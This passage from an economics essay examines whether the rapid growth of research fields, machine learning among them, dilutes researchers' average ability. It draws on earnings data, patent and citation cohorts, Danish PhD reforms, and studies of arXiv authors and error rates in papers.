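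| Growth of headcount | Fall in average ability | φ with constant ability | φ with falling ability | Increase in predicted long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 1.18% a year | −0.72 | 0.07 | 1.85 times |
| 2.6% a year | 0.86% a year | −0.72 | −0.15 | 1.5 times |
| 3.1% a year | 1.18% a year | −1.10 | −0.31 | 1.6 times |

With the faster headcount growth, φ is still negative after the correction. The later estimate of a 52.6% fall by 2021, or 1.22% a year, would make φ about 0.09 with the other inputs in the first row unchanged.

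These rates are close to the 1% a year that Bloom and colleagues added to the college wage as a rough adjustment. By their figures for the whole economy, a decline in ability of 1.2% a year explains just under a quarter of the fall in research productivity since 1930. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that it explains nearly half. Their share is larger because they start in 1960, use slower growth in research input and treat productivity growth as constant.

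### The dispute over total factor productivity

All these values of φ rely on total factor productivity as a measure of ideas, which critics have objected to. The output from a given amount of labour and capital also depends on how quickly firms adopt ideas, how well markets move workers and capital to the best firms, and how accurately statisticians measure prices. The Conversation's *No, we aren't running out of new ideas* calls total factor productivity a "rather convoluted measure" and warns against reading the trend too simply.

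More recent evidence looks separately at how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the study found no systematic long-term decline in patenting after controlling for research input. If patents measure ideas, ideas have not become harder to find. But firms can also patent more because the law or their strategy has changed, and a patent today may contain less of an idea than one from 1980.

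Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, raise another difficulty, the timing of research. They object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's productivity growth by the number of researchers that year. In agriculture, which has unusually good records, research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years but loses value with time. If research grew steadily, a fixed delay would not by itself make the ratio trend downward, but the loss of value could, because a growing share of research might go into replacing old knowledge.

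Alston and Pardey accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity growth, but they dispute the assumption that a constant flow of new ideas should produce a constant percentage rate of growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* traces Bloom and colleagues' test to a growth model by the economist Paul Romer, in which productivity growth equals research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. The OECD notes that many economists do not adopt this framing.

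Bloom and colleagues can answer the complaint about total factor productivity, because their findings do not depend on it. They also measured chip density, crop yields, deaths from disease and the sales of individual firms, and research productivity fell in nearly all of these cases, though it rose in one of their two series for cotton. But most of these cases still use percentage growth.

The evidence on new drugs avoids both problems. Bloom and colleagues count the drugs that American regulators approve each year, without using growth rates. Approvals showed little trend while research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, so approvals per effective researcher fell to about a fifth of their 1970 level. This ratio had fallen even further by 2007 before partly recovering. The count doesn't measure how much each drug is worth, and some of the added effort may have gone into repeating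 other companies' failures. Still, dilution at the rate Ekerdt and Wu estimate would explain only about a third of the annual decline.

For the question of average ability, the dispute matters less than it might seem. Ekerdt and Wu estimate the fall in ability from employment and earnings alone. Total factor productivity comes in only when they calculate φ, and it cancels out of the proportional change in predicted growth:

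corrected r ÷ uncorrected r = growth of L ÷ growth of Z = 1/(1 − δ)

In their figures δ is 1.18 divided by 2.6, or about 0.46, and 1/(1 − δ) is about 1.85. Measuring ideas by patents or crop yields would give a different φ but the same proportional correction. An error in the estimate of ability, however, would directly affect the correction.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The most vulnerable assumption is that selection caused the entire increase in earnings inequality among graduates, which Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge. Economists have proposed many other reasons why American pay became more unequal after 1960, including technology and the decline of trade unions. Inequality also rose, though by less, among workers without degrees. If colleges were increasingly taking the ablest people out of that group, selection alone should have made those who remained more alike.

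Ekerdt and Wu considered subtracting the increase among workers without degrees, to remove whatever had affected everyone. They decided against it because earnings vary much more in that group than among researchers, which suggests to them that the causes are specific to that group. They add that other influences on researchers' pay might have become more equal over time, in which case they would have underestimated selection.

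The estimated fall in average ability would still be large if selection caused only part of the increase in inequality. In a rough calculation for the college decision alone, the lognormal curve gives a fall of 55% if selection caused all of the increase, 45% if it caused half and 36% if it caused a quarter. (The first figure is higher than Ekerdt and Wu's 49% partly because it leaves out the small gain from selection among graduates.) Even a fall of 36% would raise φ from −0.72 to about −0.2.

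This result is less fragile partly because Ekerdt and Wu's model assumes that people with more general ability are always more likely to go to college. Any expansion of college enrollment therefore lowers graduates' average ability, and the earnings data determine only by how much. Ekerdt and Wu defend the assumption with a large literature on education. They also cite Carneiro and Lee, who estimated that the extra pay from a degree would have been about 30% higher if graduates' ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. Ekerdt and Wu's model gives 32%.

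The model also assumes that general ability has no influence on which graduates go into research. This assumption is less noticeable but may matter more for researchers. It means that a person who barely got into college is as likely to become a researcher as the best student in the class, so the whole decline in graduates' average ability passes on to researchers. In reality, doctoral programmes and research employers select on grades and test scores, and many of the additional graduates were never likely to do research.

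If researchers had instead always been the top of the labour force in general ability, with the same spread of ability, their expansion from 0.6% to 1.4% of the labour force would have lowered their average by about 30%. The actual decline may well lie between this figure and Ekerdt and Wu's estimate. Their supplement reports that the test scores of scientists and engineers fell between two generations, which is evidence that some of the decline occurred in research.

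The link between pay and research output is also weak in places. Universities often pay by rank and seniority, and companies cannot charge for all the benefits when others use their discoveries. Both would make earnings vary less than output, so the gap between the marginal and the average researcher would be wider in output than in pay, and dilution would be worse than the estimates imply. The survey data also cut off the highest salaries. The estimates could instead overstate dilution where pay reflects bargaining power or the luck of joining a successful company.

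### Comparisons with other sectors

Economists have asked the same question about services, where measured productivity grows more slowly than in manufacturing. Young (2014), in *Structural transformation, the mismeasurement of productivity growth, and the cost disease*, proposed that selection might explain part of the gap. As workers move from manufacturing into services, the people best suited to manufacturing stay there, while services take on people less suited to service work. Measured productivity then rises in the shrinking sector and falls in the growing one, even if technology improves equally in both.

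Young tested this using changes in defence spending, which alter the demand for workers for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing growing and shrinking industries would not be enough, since an industry may grow or shrink because its productivity has changed. Young found that workers' average effectiveness falls substantially as an industry's share of employment rises. The estimate was imprecise, but large enough to make equal productivity growth in goods and services plausible.

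Shu used a more flexible Roy model and instead found that selection contributes little to the slow productivity growth of services overall. The results differ because Shu's model allows selection to run in opposite directions in different industries, rather than assuming the same kind of selection everywhere.

Shu found that people who moved from manufacturing into professional services earned more than the existing workforce there. Research resembles professional services in its pay and its reliance on graduates, so this is a reason to doubt that newcomers to research must be weaker. But Ekerdt and Wu's direct data on researchers, from surveys in 2013 and 2015, show that recent entrants and people about to leave both earned about 6% less than those who stayed. This agrees with Young on the direction of selection, although the difference is modest.

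### Fields that recruit graduates

Most people who could join a field such as machine learning already have a degree or would get one anyway, so the field's growth does not depend on more people going to college. Rising college attendance, Ekerdt and Wu's main source of dilution, therefore hardly applies to it. Graduates may have become less able on average since 1960, but that would affect machine learning whether it grew or not.

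Graduates' decisions to go into research are a closer comparison for machine learning, and the estimated dilution there is small. Ekerdt and Wu's parameters imply that the marginal researcher among graduates has about 93% of the average researcher's ability, so δ is about 0.07. If that held over a tenfold expansion, average ability would fall by 15% and effective input would rise 8.5 times. With a δ of 0.46, the estimate for American research as a whole, effective input would rise only about 3.5 times. If machine learning resembles research in general, applying the national estimate to it would therefore greatly exaggerate the dilution.

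Machine learning may not resemble research in general. Ekerdt and Wu treat all research as one occupation with one kind of ability, but a person who is good at chemistry may be mediocre at machine learning. A narrower field probably depends on more specific talents, which would increase both the spread of ability and the dilution. The share of graduates in research changed by only two percentage points in the 57 years of their data, so a much faster expansion is well outside the range they observed.

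δ would also be higher if researchers' pay varied less than their output. If a 1% difference in pay represented a 3% difference in output, δ among graduates would be about 0.2 instead of 0.07, and a tenfold expansion would multiply effective input by about 6. This is still far less dilution than in the national estimate.

A comparable study of machine learning would have to follow the pay of people who enter and leave the field. Rapidly rising salaries would complicate the comparison, because a newcomer hired at this year's rates can earn more than a more capable colleague who joined three years ago. Economists would need to compare people with the same experience who negotiated their pay at about the same time.

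## Evidence from test scores, patents and sudden expansions

Pay is hard to interpret as a measure of ability in a field where salaries are rising fast, so other measures are useful. Some studies compare the test scores, patents or publications of people who entered a field at different times. Others look at what happens when a government or an outside event suddenly enlarges a field.

### Test scores of scientists and engineers

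The National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth have followed two groups of young Americans, one since 1979 and the other since 1997. Members of both groups took the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of reading and mathematics that the military uses to screen recruits. Ekerdt and Wu found that, among people who went on to work in science and engineering, scores were lower and more spread out in the 1997 group than in the 1979 group. The scores of people in other occupations showed no such change.

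Ekerdt and Wu used scores that other economists had adjusted to make the two surveys comparable. They first counted anyone who had reported a science or engineering job within 25 years of the start of the survey. That definition includes people who tried the work briefly and left, so they repeated the comparison with people who had spent more than half their working hours in such jobs, and found the same result.

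Selection theory predicts that when an occupation expands, the average of its members falls and the spread rises. If an occupation takes the top 5% of a normal distribution, its members average 2.06 standard deviations above the population mean, and the standard deviation among them is 0.37. If it expands to the top 10%, the average falls to 1.75 and the standard deviation rises to 0.41. Worse schooling, by contrast, would probably have lowered scores in other occupations as well.

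Test scores also avoid several problems with other measures, because people took the test before their careers began. The scores cannot reflect inexperience, crowded research topics, a shortage of easy discoveries, or the growing amount that researchers have to learn, which Ekerdt and Wu mention as a possible reason for weaker patent records in later cohorts.

The comparison covers scientists, engineers and related workers, many of whom do no research, so the fall in scores could have come from growth in technical jobs that were never very selective. Employers may also have begun to choose people for skills that the test does not measure, such as programming. That would lower the average score and widen the spread even if the new recruits were just as good at the work. A test for military recruits also probably distinguishes poorly between the people at the very top, who matter most in research.

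The test scores are at best indirect evidence about machine learning. The younger group includes people who were starting their careers as the field began to grow, but machine learning researchers can only be a tiny part of it. The field could also have attracted the best of a weaker generation of scientists and engineers.

### Patents by entry cohort

Patents are closer to research output than test scores are. Ekerdt and Wu took American patents from 1980 to 2019 and grouped inventors into cohorts by the year of their first patent. For each year in which an inventor received patents, they counted the citations to those patents over the next ten years. They used only the first ten years of each inventor's career, to limit the effect of experience, and compared inventors whose patents were granted in the same year.

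The table shows how the later cohorts compare with people who received their first patent in the 1980s.

| Decade of first patent | Difference in log citations | Equivalent difference in citations | Difference in log citations, adjusted for technology and number of co-inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | −0.140 | 13% fewer | −0.134 |
| 2000s | −0.362 | 30% fewer | −0.343 |
| 2010s | −0.567 | 43% fewer | −0.543 |

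The figures are precise, with standard errors of 0.004 or less. Ekerdt and Wu found a similar pattern when they counted breakthrough patents instead of citations. On that measure, however, the difference between the 1980s and 1990s cohorts was too small to distinguish from zero after the adjustments in the last column.

Comparing patents from the same year addresses a common objection to this kind of evidence, that inventors and patent examiners may cite more or fewer patents than they used to. The comparison removes any such change that affects all the patents equally. Some technologies also attract more citations than others, but adjusting for this, with a separate trend for each type of patent, makes little difference to the results. Adjusting for the number of co-inventors hardly changes the decline either, so larger teams do not explain it.

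Experience is a more serious problem. Because the data include only the first ten years of each career, people who entered in the 1980s never appear in the same year as people who entered in the 2000s. The regression can compare them only through the 1990s entrants, who overlap with both. When two cohorts overlap, the earlier one has more experience, by roughly five years on average if the same number of people enter each year.

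This could produce a steady decline even if ability never changed. Suppose that inventors who are still active receive about 4% more citations a year for each additional year of experience. Each decade's entrants would then appear worse than the previous decade's by about 0.2 in log citations, giving cumulative differences of −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, which are close to what Ekerdt and Wu found.

Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge the problem and point out that average experience is similar in all four cohorts, at about two years. But this does not remove the bias, because in any single year the earlier cohort is still more experienced. They also note that experience may be worth less than it used to be, if inventors now must spend longer learning what is already known.

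The size of the decline is another reason for caution. A fall of 0.567 over three decades is about 1.9% a year, while Ekerdt and Wu's main estimate, based on earnings, is about 1.2%. The estimates cover different people and periods, so they need not match, but the patent figures probably reflect something besides a decline in ability.

### Selective attrition

Experienced researchers may do better because they have learned more, or because the weaker members of their cohort have left. The second effect, called selective attrition, can make a young cohort look worse than an old one even if the two were equally good at the same age.

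Suppose half of every cohort produces two papers a year per person and half produces one, and the less productive half leaves within ten years. A new cohort averages 1.5 papers per person each year, and after ten years it averages 2. Someone who compared a new cohort with an old one in the same year might conclude that recruits had got worse, although the two cohorts were identical when they started.

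In *Publish or Perish*, Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009. (Bruce Weinberg, whose seminar on the same research was discussed in the first section, is a co-author.) In biomedicine the first author is usually a junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last author usually runs the laboratory, so Yu and colleagues analyzed the two roles separately. They also removed differences between years and subfields before measuring the effect of experience.

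When Yu and colleagues compared different people at different career stages, citations rose early in the career and later fell. Articles received the most citations when the first author had 6–10 years of experience or the last author had 11–15. They then compared each author's articles only with that author's other articles in the same role. The early rise disappeared, and citations fell throughout the career. In this second comparison, articles from the least experienced stage received 19 more citations than those from the most experienced stage for first authors, and 14 more for last authors, compared with an average of 29.5 citations per article.

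These results are consistent with each other if less able authors leave sooner. Yu and colleagues measured ability by each author's typical citation count, after allowing for experience. They found that last authors with 1–5 years of experience were about 8 citations below the average, while those still publishing at the end of a career were about 3 above it. This 11-citation gap is more than a third of the citations an average article receives.

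Another possible explanation is that earlier cohorts really were better. Anyone with 30 years of experience in this data entered the field by 1979, so the most experienced authors come from the earliest cohorts. Yu and colleagues helped separate the two explanations by looking only at last authors whose careers lasted at least 20 years, which removed most of the people who left early. Among these authors, citations no longer rose at the start of the career, even in comparisons between different people. This suggests that attrition was the main cause of the rise, though it does not rule out some decline between cohorts.

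If inventors behave like biomedical researchers, selective attrition could account for much of the patent result. In the comparison between different people, articles by first authors with 6–10 years of experience received about 3.3 more citations (11% of the average) than articles by newcomers. Researchers also published more articles each year as they gained experience, up to a peak at 21–25 years. Ekerdt and Wu's measure adds up citations to all of an inventor's patents in a year, so it would capture both effects. An increase of 4% a year is therefore plausible, although patents may not follow the same pattern as biomedical articles.

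To compare cohorts fairly, researchers need to observe them at the same career stage and include people who later leave. Ideally, they would measure everyone's work over a fixed period, such as the first five years after entry, and count anyone who stops publishing as producing nothing from then on. They would also have to allow for changes in how easy it is to publish.

### The effect of having a young workforce

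Fast growth can also lower a field's average ability without any change in who enters. A larger proportion of the field's researchers are then recent entrants, and the weaker ones among them have not left yet.

In another invented example, half of each year's entrants produce two units of research a year and stay for 30 years. The other half produce one unit a year and leave after three years. If the number of entrants is constant, people from the stronger half make up most of the field, and average ability is 1.91. If the number of entrants doubles every two years, average ability is 1.61, or 16% lower.

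This decline is temporary. When growth slows, the weaker entrants leave faster than new ones replace them and the average recovers, whereas a decline caused by quality dilution would persist. A study that looked at machine learning only during rapid growth could easily confuse the two declines.

The temporary decline still matters for estimates of research input, though. Whatever causes the decline, headcount in the example overstates effective input while the field is growing fast. Any correction for this should shrink when growth slows.

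### Authors who publish once

*Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator* (Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller, 2024) uses language models to identify about 152,000 publications that report clinical trials of medicines, and compares them with other medical papers that cite trials, such as reviews, observational studies and laboratory work. Between 2010 and 2022, the number and quality of the trials stayed about the same, while the number of other papers nearly doubled and several measures of their quality fell. In some parts of medicine, the share of junior authors who continue to publish has also fallen sharply.

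One of these measures was whether junior authors continued in research. Among first authors of the other papers, the share who published again the following year fell from about 15% for 2013 papers to about 8% for 2019 papers. Durvasula and colleagues found a similar trend when they allowed two or three years for the next publication. They interpret the trend as suggestive evidence that the average quality of this research is declining.

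If there were 100 first authors in 2013 and 200 in 2019, such a fall would mean that about 15 of the first group and 16 of the second published again the following year. Almost all the growth would then have come from people who did not publish again the following year.

Ordinary selective attrition cannot explain this result, because the comparison is between people at the same point after a similar publication. But leaving research is not always a sign of low ability. Jobs may have become scarcer, or junior authors may have moved to companies that publish little. Some may also have published next in journals the database does not cover.

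Many of these authors may never have intended to become researchers. Durvasula and colleagues cite medical training programmes that expect students and doctors to publish, and they found rapid growth in literature reviews, which are easy to produce. The number of papers that the National Library of Medicine labels as reviews rose by 59% between 2013 and 2019. A doctor who writes one review and returns to treating patients counts as an author but has not failed as a scientist. If many authors are like this, the main error is in the headcount, which includes people who do very little research.

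The decline was also concentrated among less prominent researchers. The median senior author's citations from leading journals fell from 3 to 1, while their papers per year rose from 3 to 5. At the 90th percentile, both papers and citations were stable. We would expect this pattern if the field had added many marginal papers while its productive core stayed much the same. It offers little support for the idea that the best researchers had become worse.

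Durvasula and colleagues attribute the stability of trials partly to how hard they are to run. A trial needs patients, suitable hospitals and evidence that will satisfy regulators, whereas almost anyone with access to a library can write a review. Machine learning papers also differ in how much computing power and data they require. If the same pattern holds there, counting authors will exaggerate the growth of research most in areas where papers require little of either.

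### Denmark's expansion of doctoral places

Cohorts decades apart are hard to compare because so much else changes in between. A sudden expansion makes it possible to compare cohorts closer together in time, and if the government decides on the expansion, the growth isn't caused by a change in who applies.

According to Bocconi University's *Unlocking Growth*, Denmark introduced a series of reforms from 2002 that doubled the number of PhD places, subsidised companies' research and development and gave universities more money. *Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2024) studies policies of this kind using Danish records of who obtains a PhD and who becomes an inventor. In its model, people differ in talent, wealth and what they want to do.

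Ekerdt and Wu cite the study as evidence that research selects for ability. They describe a substantial drop in the average IQ of people starting PhDs as enrolment expanded. This is more direct evidence of dilution than the patent data. The measure does not depend on pay, publications or citations, and the drop happened too quickly for a slow trend in education to be an obvious explanation.

Selection theory gives a rough estimate of the drop to expect. If PhD students had been the top 1% of the population by IQ and the intake grew to the top 2%, their average would fall by 3.7 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. The additional students, who would make up half of the new intake, would average about 7 points below the original ones. If the correlation between IQ and whatever decides admission were 0.5 instead of 1, both figures would be half as large.

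A much larger drop than this would suggest that something besides the number of places had changed. New places might have gone mainly to subjects whose students have lower average IQs, or universities might have relaxed their standards to fill places quickly. An expansion can also raise the average by admitting talented people who previously lacked the money or the opportunity. The average fell in Denmark, which suggests that this effect was too small there to offset the others.

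Research ability depends on persistence, taste in problems and technical knowledge as well as IQ, so research output per person could have fallen by less or more than the drop in IQ would imply. If the additional students were as good as the original ones in these other respects, they may have been almost as productive.

The fall in Denmark is compatible with Cole and Meyer's finding of stable cohorts in American physics, because their standard was only one cited publication.

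Positive selection also affects what governments can achieve by subsidizing research. Subsidies lead companies to seek more researchers, but if the most talented people are already doing research, the companies have to hire less talented ones. Ekerdt and Wu report that this makes research subsidies less effective in the model of Akcigit and colleagues, and that the subsidies work better when combined with support for education.

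The Danish expansion was fast, like that of machine learning, but it had different causes. The Danish government created places that universities had to fill, largely from a population that had not grown. In machine learning, the number of applicants rose along with the number of places. Average ability can rise then if enough of the new applicants are good and the field can identify them, as the second section showed. The Danish result is therefore a better guide to fields where places grow faster than the number of applicants.

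### Other kinds of expansion

Some expansions come from removing a barrier rather than adding places. In the 1960s Italy let students from technical schools enroll in university science degrees, most of which had been closed to them. Such a reform can bring in people as able as existing students, so average ability need not fall. But a science degree also opens up careers outside research. If the best of the new graduates take those careers, the number of graduates will overstate what the reform added to research. Barriers to machine learning have fallen in a milder way, since free courses and software have made it easier to learn without attending a leading university.

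The information technology boom of the late 1990s is a closer parallel, because employers' demand drove it. It drew young workers into the industry in France and other countries. If people who enter during a boom are earning less than their contemporaries ten or fifteen years later, they may have been weaker from the start, or their skills may have become obsolete as the technology changed.

Records from before and after the boom could help to tell these explanations apart. If the boom attracted weaker people, they should have worse school results than people who entered the same industry in normal years, and should lag behind in any later job. If their skills became obsolete, the gap should open gradually and be widest in the most technical jobs. In that case, the entrants contributed as much research as anyone else during the boom, so they did not dilute the field at the time, but their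 contribution declined faster afterwards. Machine learning methods change quickly enough to make this a real possibility, so low pay or output among former boom entrants would not by itself show that the field had recruited badly.

The people who join a growing field can also be unusually strong. After the Soviet Union collapsed, accomplished Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States. They came from outside the existing American pool, so they could raise the average ability of mathematicians in the country as well as their number.

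Even so, output per person might fall after such an influx. If universities do not create more posts, strong newcomers take some of the jobs that other mathematicians would have had, and people working on the same topics compete to solve the same problems. Total output then rises by less than the newcomers produce. To distinguish this crowding from dilution (a fall in the average quality of researchers), an analyst would need to know what the newcomers had produced before they arrived and what happened to the people already working in their subjects.

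Experienced physicists and mathematicians who move into machine learning have established research records, as the Soviet arrivals did. But they have to learn a new subject, so their records are a less reliable guide to how well they will do. Machine learning has also created many new jobs as it has grown, so each strong entrant is less likely to displace somebody else.

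## Publication records of new machine learning authors

New students and scientists who move into machine learning usually publish in the field eventually, so publication records give the fullest count of newcomers. They are a much weaker measure of newcomers' ability. The most detailed study, by Li and colleagues, followed computer science authors from 2010 to 2025.

### Growth in authors and growth in papers

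Li and colleagues used about 850,000 computer science papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them formally. They also used 5.1 million formal publications from DBLP, an index of computer science journals and conferences, and submissions to the ICLR conference, including those it rejected.

Each paper is divided equally among its authors, so each of four co-authors gets a quarter of a paper. These shares add up to the number of papers, so that number can only grow if there are more authors or if average output per author rises.

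Between 2017 and 2025, the number of ICLR authors grew 25-fold and submissions grew 23.9-fold, so submissions per author fell by about 4.5%. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in authors accounts for 101.4% of the growth in submissions (the logarithm of 25.0 divided by that of 23.9). The share is above 100% because the fall in submissions per author offset part of the growth in authors.

The other sources give similar results. The author share is 106% for arXiv between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, and 134% for DBLP up to 2021–2023. On arXiv, it was still 99% between 2022 and 2025, when AI writing tools were spreading, so higher average output explains almost none of the recent growth either. Eight AI-related categories accounted for about 70% of the increase in computer science papers on arXiv.

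However, the field has grown more slowly than arXiv counts suggest. The number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023, while the number of formal publications in DBLP only doubled. Part of the difference is that people who already published in journals and conferences started posting preprints too. Counting arXiv authors would therefore overstate the growth of research input even if average researcher quality had not fallen.

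The number of authors was growing faster than the number of papers long before the current boom. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) studied publications sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery between 1990 and 2012. Papers grew by 9.3% a year and authors by 10.6%. Authors whose publications spanned five years or more also grew by 10.6% a year, so the share of authors with shorter careers did not rise.

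### Newcomers and continuing authors

Between 2021 and 2025, the number of people posting computer science papers on arXiv each year nearly doubled, from about 156,000 to 309,000. The table uses Li and colleagues' four groups of authors. Each group's total is its number of authors multiplied by their average.

| Group | Authors | Average papers in 2021 | Average papers in 2025 | Total papers in 2021 | Total papers in 2025 |
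|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted their first paper after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 | – | 66,900 |
| Returned after posting nothing in 2021 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 | – | 18,000 |
| Posted in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 47,600 | 67,300 |
| Posted in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – | 29,900 | – |

Average output per author fell by only 1% while the number of authors doubled, which implies a dilution rate, δ, of about 0.015. Newcomers produced about a third as much per head as continuing authors. If papers are treated as a measure of ability, this might suggest that the marginal researcher is only a third as good as an established one, which would make δ about 0.67. The estimates differ so much because continuing authors raised their output by 41% and many authors with low output left.

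About three quarters of the people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had published before, most often in computer science. The annual number of entrants with earlier computer science publications grew 6.9-fold over the period, more slowly than the number who had published only in other fields (19.9-fold) or the number with no earlier publications (20.9-fold).

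In 2024, about 26,000 entrants had previously published only outside computer science. Of these, 40% came from the life sciences and medicine, 35% from engineering, 8% from physics and astronomy, and 3% from mathematics. Some may be applying existing methods to their own subjects, so they count as machine learning authors without adding much to research on machine learning itself.

### Reasons not to read the gap as ability

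If less productive authors are more likely to leave, that alone would make continuing authors publish more than newcomers. Newcomers averaged 0.33 in 2025, almost the same as the 0.34 averaged in 2021 by authors who later left. A fairer baseline would be people who first posted between 2018 and 2021 and were active in 2021, but Li and colleagues do not report that group's average separately.

Newcomers also had less time to publish. About 131,000 of the 204,000 posted their first paper during 2025, so their count covers only part of a year. The count also includes only computer science papers on arXiv, so a medical researcher who posts one paper there and publishes five articles in medical journals appears far less productive than they are.

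Because teams have grown, whether researchers seem to have become more or less productive depends on how one divides credit for papers. The average computer science paper on arXiv had 2.6 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.75 in 2023–2025. Between those periods, the number of papers per author rose by 53%. Splitting the credit for each paper among its authors, however, gives a 15% fall in output per author. Counting only first authors gives a slight rise in average output between 2021 and 2025.

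The closest thing to a comparison at the same career stage is the share of authors with less than a quarter of a paper in a year, when credit for each paper is split among its authors. Among people in their first year on arXiv, this share rose from 47% in 2021 to 57% in 2025. It also rose from 20% to 27% among people who had joined at least four years earlier, so the apparent decline in output was not limited to newcomers. Li and colleagues connect the increase to larger teams, since 90% of these low-credit authors in 2025 had a single paper with at least five authors.

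AI tools may have widened the gap between newcomers and continuing authors. Someone with several projects and students can finish more papers when writing is faster, while a student with one project can finish only that one. Li and colleagues suggest that unequal access to advanced models and differences in skill may explain widening gaps, but they have no data on who used AI. Some continuing authors will also have gone from being students to running laboratories between 2021 and 2025, which tends to put their names on more papers.

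The number of papers would be a weak measure of ability even if researchers had identical careers. Blackburn and colleagues found that authors at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford published about as many papers as computer scientists elsewhere. These four departments trained between 43% and 59% of the faculty at the top 25 institutions. If they select strongly for ability, paper counts largely fail to reflect that ability.

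The performance of established researchers can also change. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet started the shift to deep learning. Those who stayed close to their earlier topics published more papers, but after the shift their papers had less impact. Previously successful researchers adapted more slowly. A newcomer trained in deep learning could therefore outperform a more able colleague whose expertise had lost its value. The citation gap between newcomers and established researchers might then shrink even while the ability of newcomers was falling.

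### Comparing successive entry cohorts

No published study appears to have made a fair comparison of researchers who entered machine learning in different years. Such a study would have to judge the quality of their work at the same career stage, include people who later left the field, and exclude or separately analyse people who were already experienced in another field.

Two studies compare earlier and later cohorts of researchers, but both do so to study gender. *Individual and gender inequality in computer science* (2023) compares cohorts from 1970 to 2000 at the same career age. *Voices of Her* (2023) compares AI researchers who first published before and after 2012.

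*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) follows new researchers in natural language processing, the branch of machine learning concerned with text, and finds that later cohorts are less likely to start out publishing at the field's own conferences. Among doctoral students, this holds with or without adjusting for their supervisors' influence. But where people publish doesn't measure the quality of their work. The study also includes only researchers with at least three first-author papers, which excludes most of the people who would lower a cohort's average.

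Citations would be a poor way to judge the cohorts. *Constructing BERT Models* (2026) examines papers that adapted BERT, an influential language model. Over three years, papers on the earliest models received about 50% more citations than papers on the latest generation. Later researchers may have done equally skilful work on an idea that others had already exploited.

Acceptance at a leading conference is no better a measure, because acceptance rates can stay the same even if quality changes. Blackburn and colleagues found that the rates at ten top computer science conferences did not change while submissions grew by a median of 4.1% a year. Individual decisions are also noisy. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that, about a third of the time, authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected at the 2021 NeurIPS conference thought the rejected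 one was better.

A better method would be to have experts judge a random sample of each cohort's early papers without knowing who wrote them. The experts would still recognise the period from the techniques used, so they would have to assess qualities that do not depend on it, such as whether the experiments support the conclusions. Automated checks for errors could cover many more papers.

### Errors and readability

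In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) warned that standards were slipping. They described papers that presented speculation as explanation, failed to identify which change had improved a result, used mathematics to impress, or misused technical terms. They suspected that the field's rapid growth was partly responsible, because newer researchers might be more prone to these habits and inexperienced reviewers might let them pass.

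Lipton and Steinhardt called this speculation. To avoid harming junior researchers, they chose examples from their own papers and those of other established researchers. One example is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. The paper included a proof that later turned out to be wrong. Such cases show that experienced authors make these mistakes too, but not whether newcomers make more of them.

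In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as incorrect formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published papers. The average number it found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Most of the mistakes were minor. The increase at NeurIPS remained when they checked only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices do not explain it.

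To test the checker, Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the mistakes it had flagged and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker also found 60% of the errors they had inserted into other papers. It is accurate enough to make a real increase plausible, although it might do better on recent papers than on older ones. More complicated papers also offer more opportunities for mistakes.

The increase in errors could reflect a fall in the average ability of authors, but it could also reflect tighter deadlines, or reviewers catching fewer errors in work of the same standard. The figures are averages for each conference and year, so they do not separate newcomers' papers from those of established authors. Sorting the same papers by when their first authors entered the field would take little extra work. If errors turned out to have risen just as much in papers by people who entered in 2012, newcomers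 would not be the main cause.

Papers also seem to have become harder to read. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) applied the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which gives lower scores to text with longer words and sentences, to the abstracts of NeurIPS papers. The average score fell from about 24 in 1987 to 13 in 2024. Sensational language became about 50% more common between 2015 and 2024. Yet when six language models rated the readability of the same abstracts, the ratings were roughly stable until 2022 and improved afterwards.

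The formula is a poor guide to ability because a more technical vocabulary also lowers the score. AI has also made fluent writing easy to produce. Fortune (2026) reported on invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS. According to GPTZero, which makes AI-text detectors, about half of the affected papers were probably written by AI or with a lot of help from it. Careless use of AI can lower the quality of any researcher's paper.

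### Reviewers

Lipton and Steinhardt pointed out that growth can also affect reviewing, by raising the number of papers per reviewer and lowering the proportion of reviewers with experience. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that submissions have increased much faster than the number of people qualified to judge them. But Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that the number of potential reviewers has kept pace, because nearly all the extra papers come from extra authors. The disagreement is about how many of those authors can review well.

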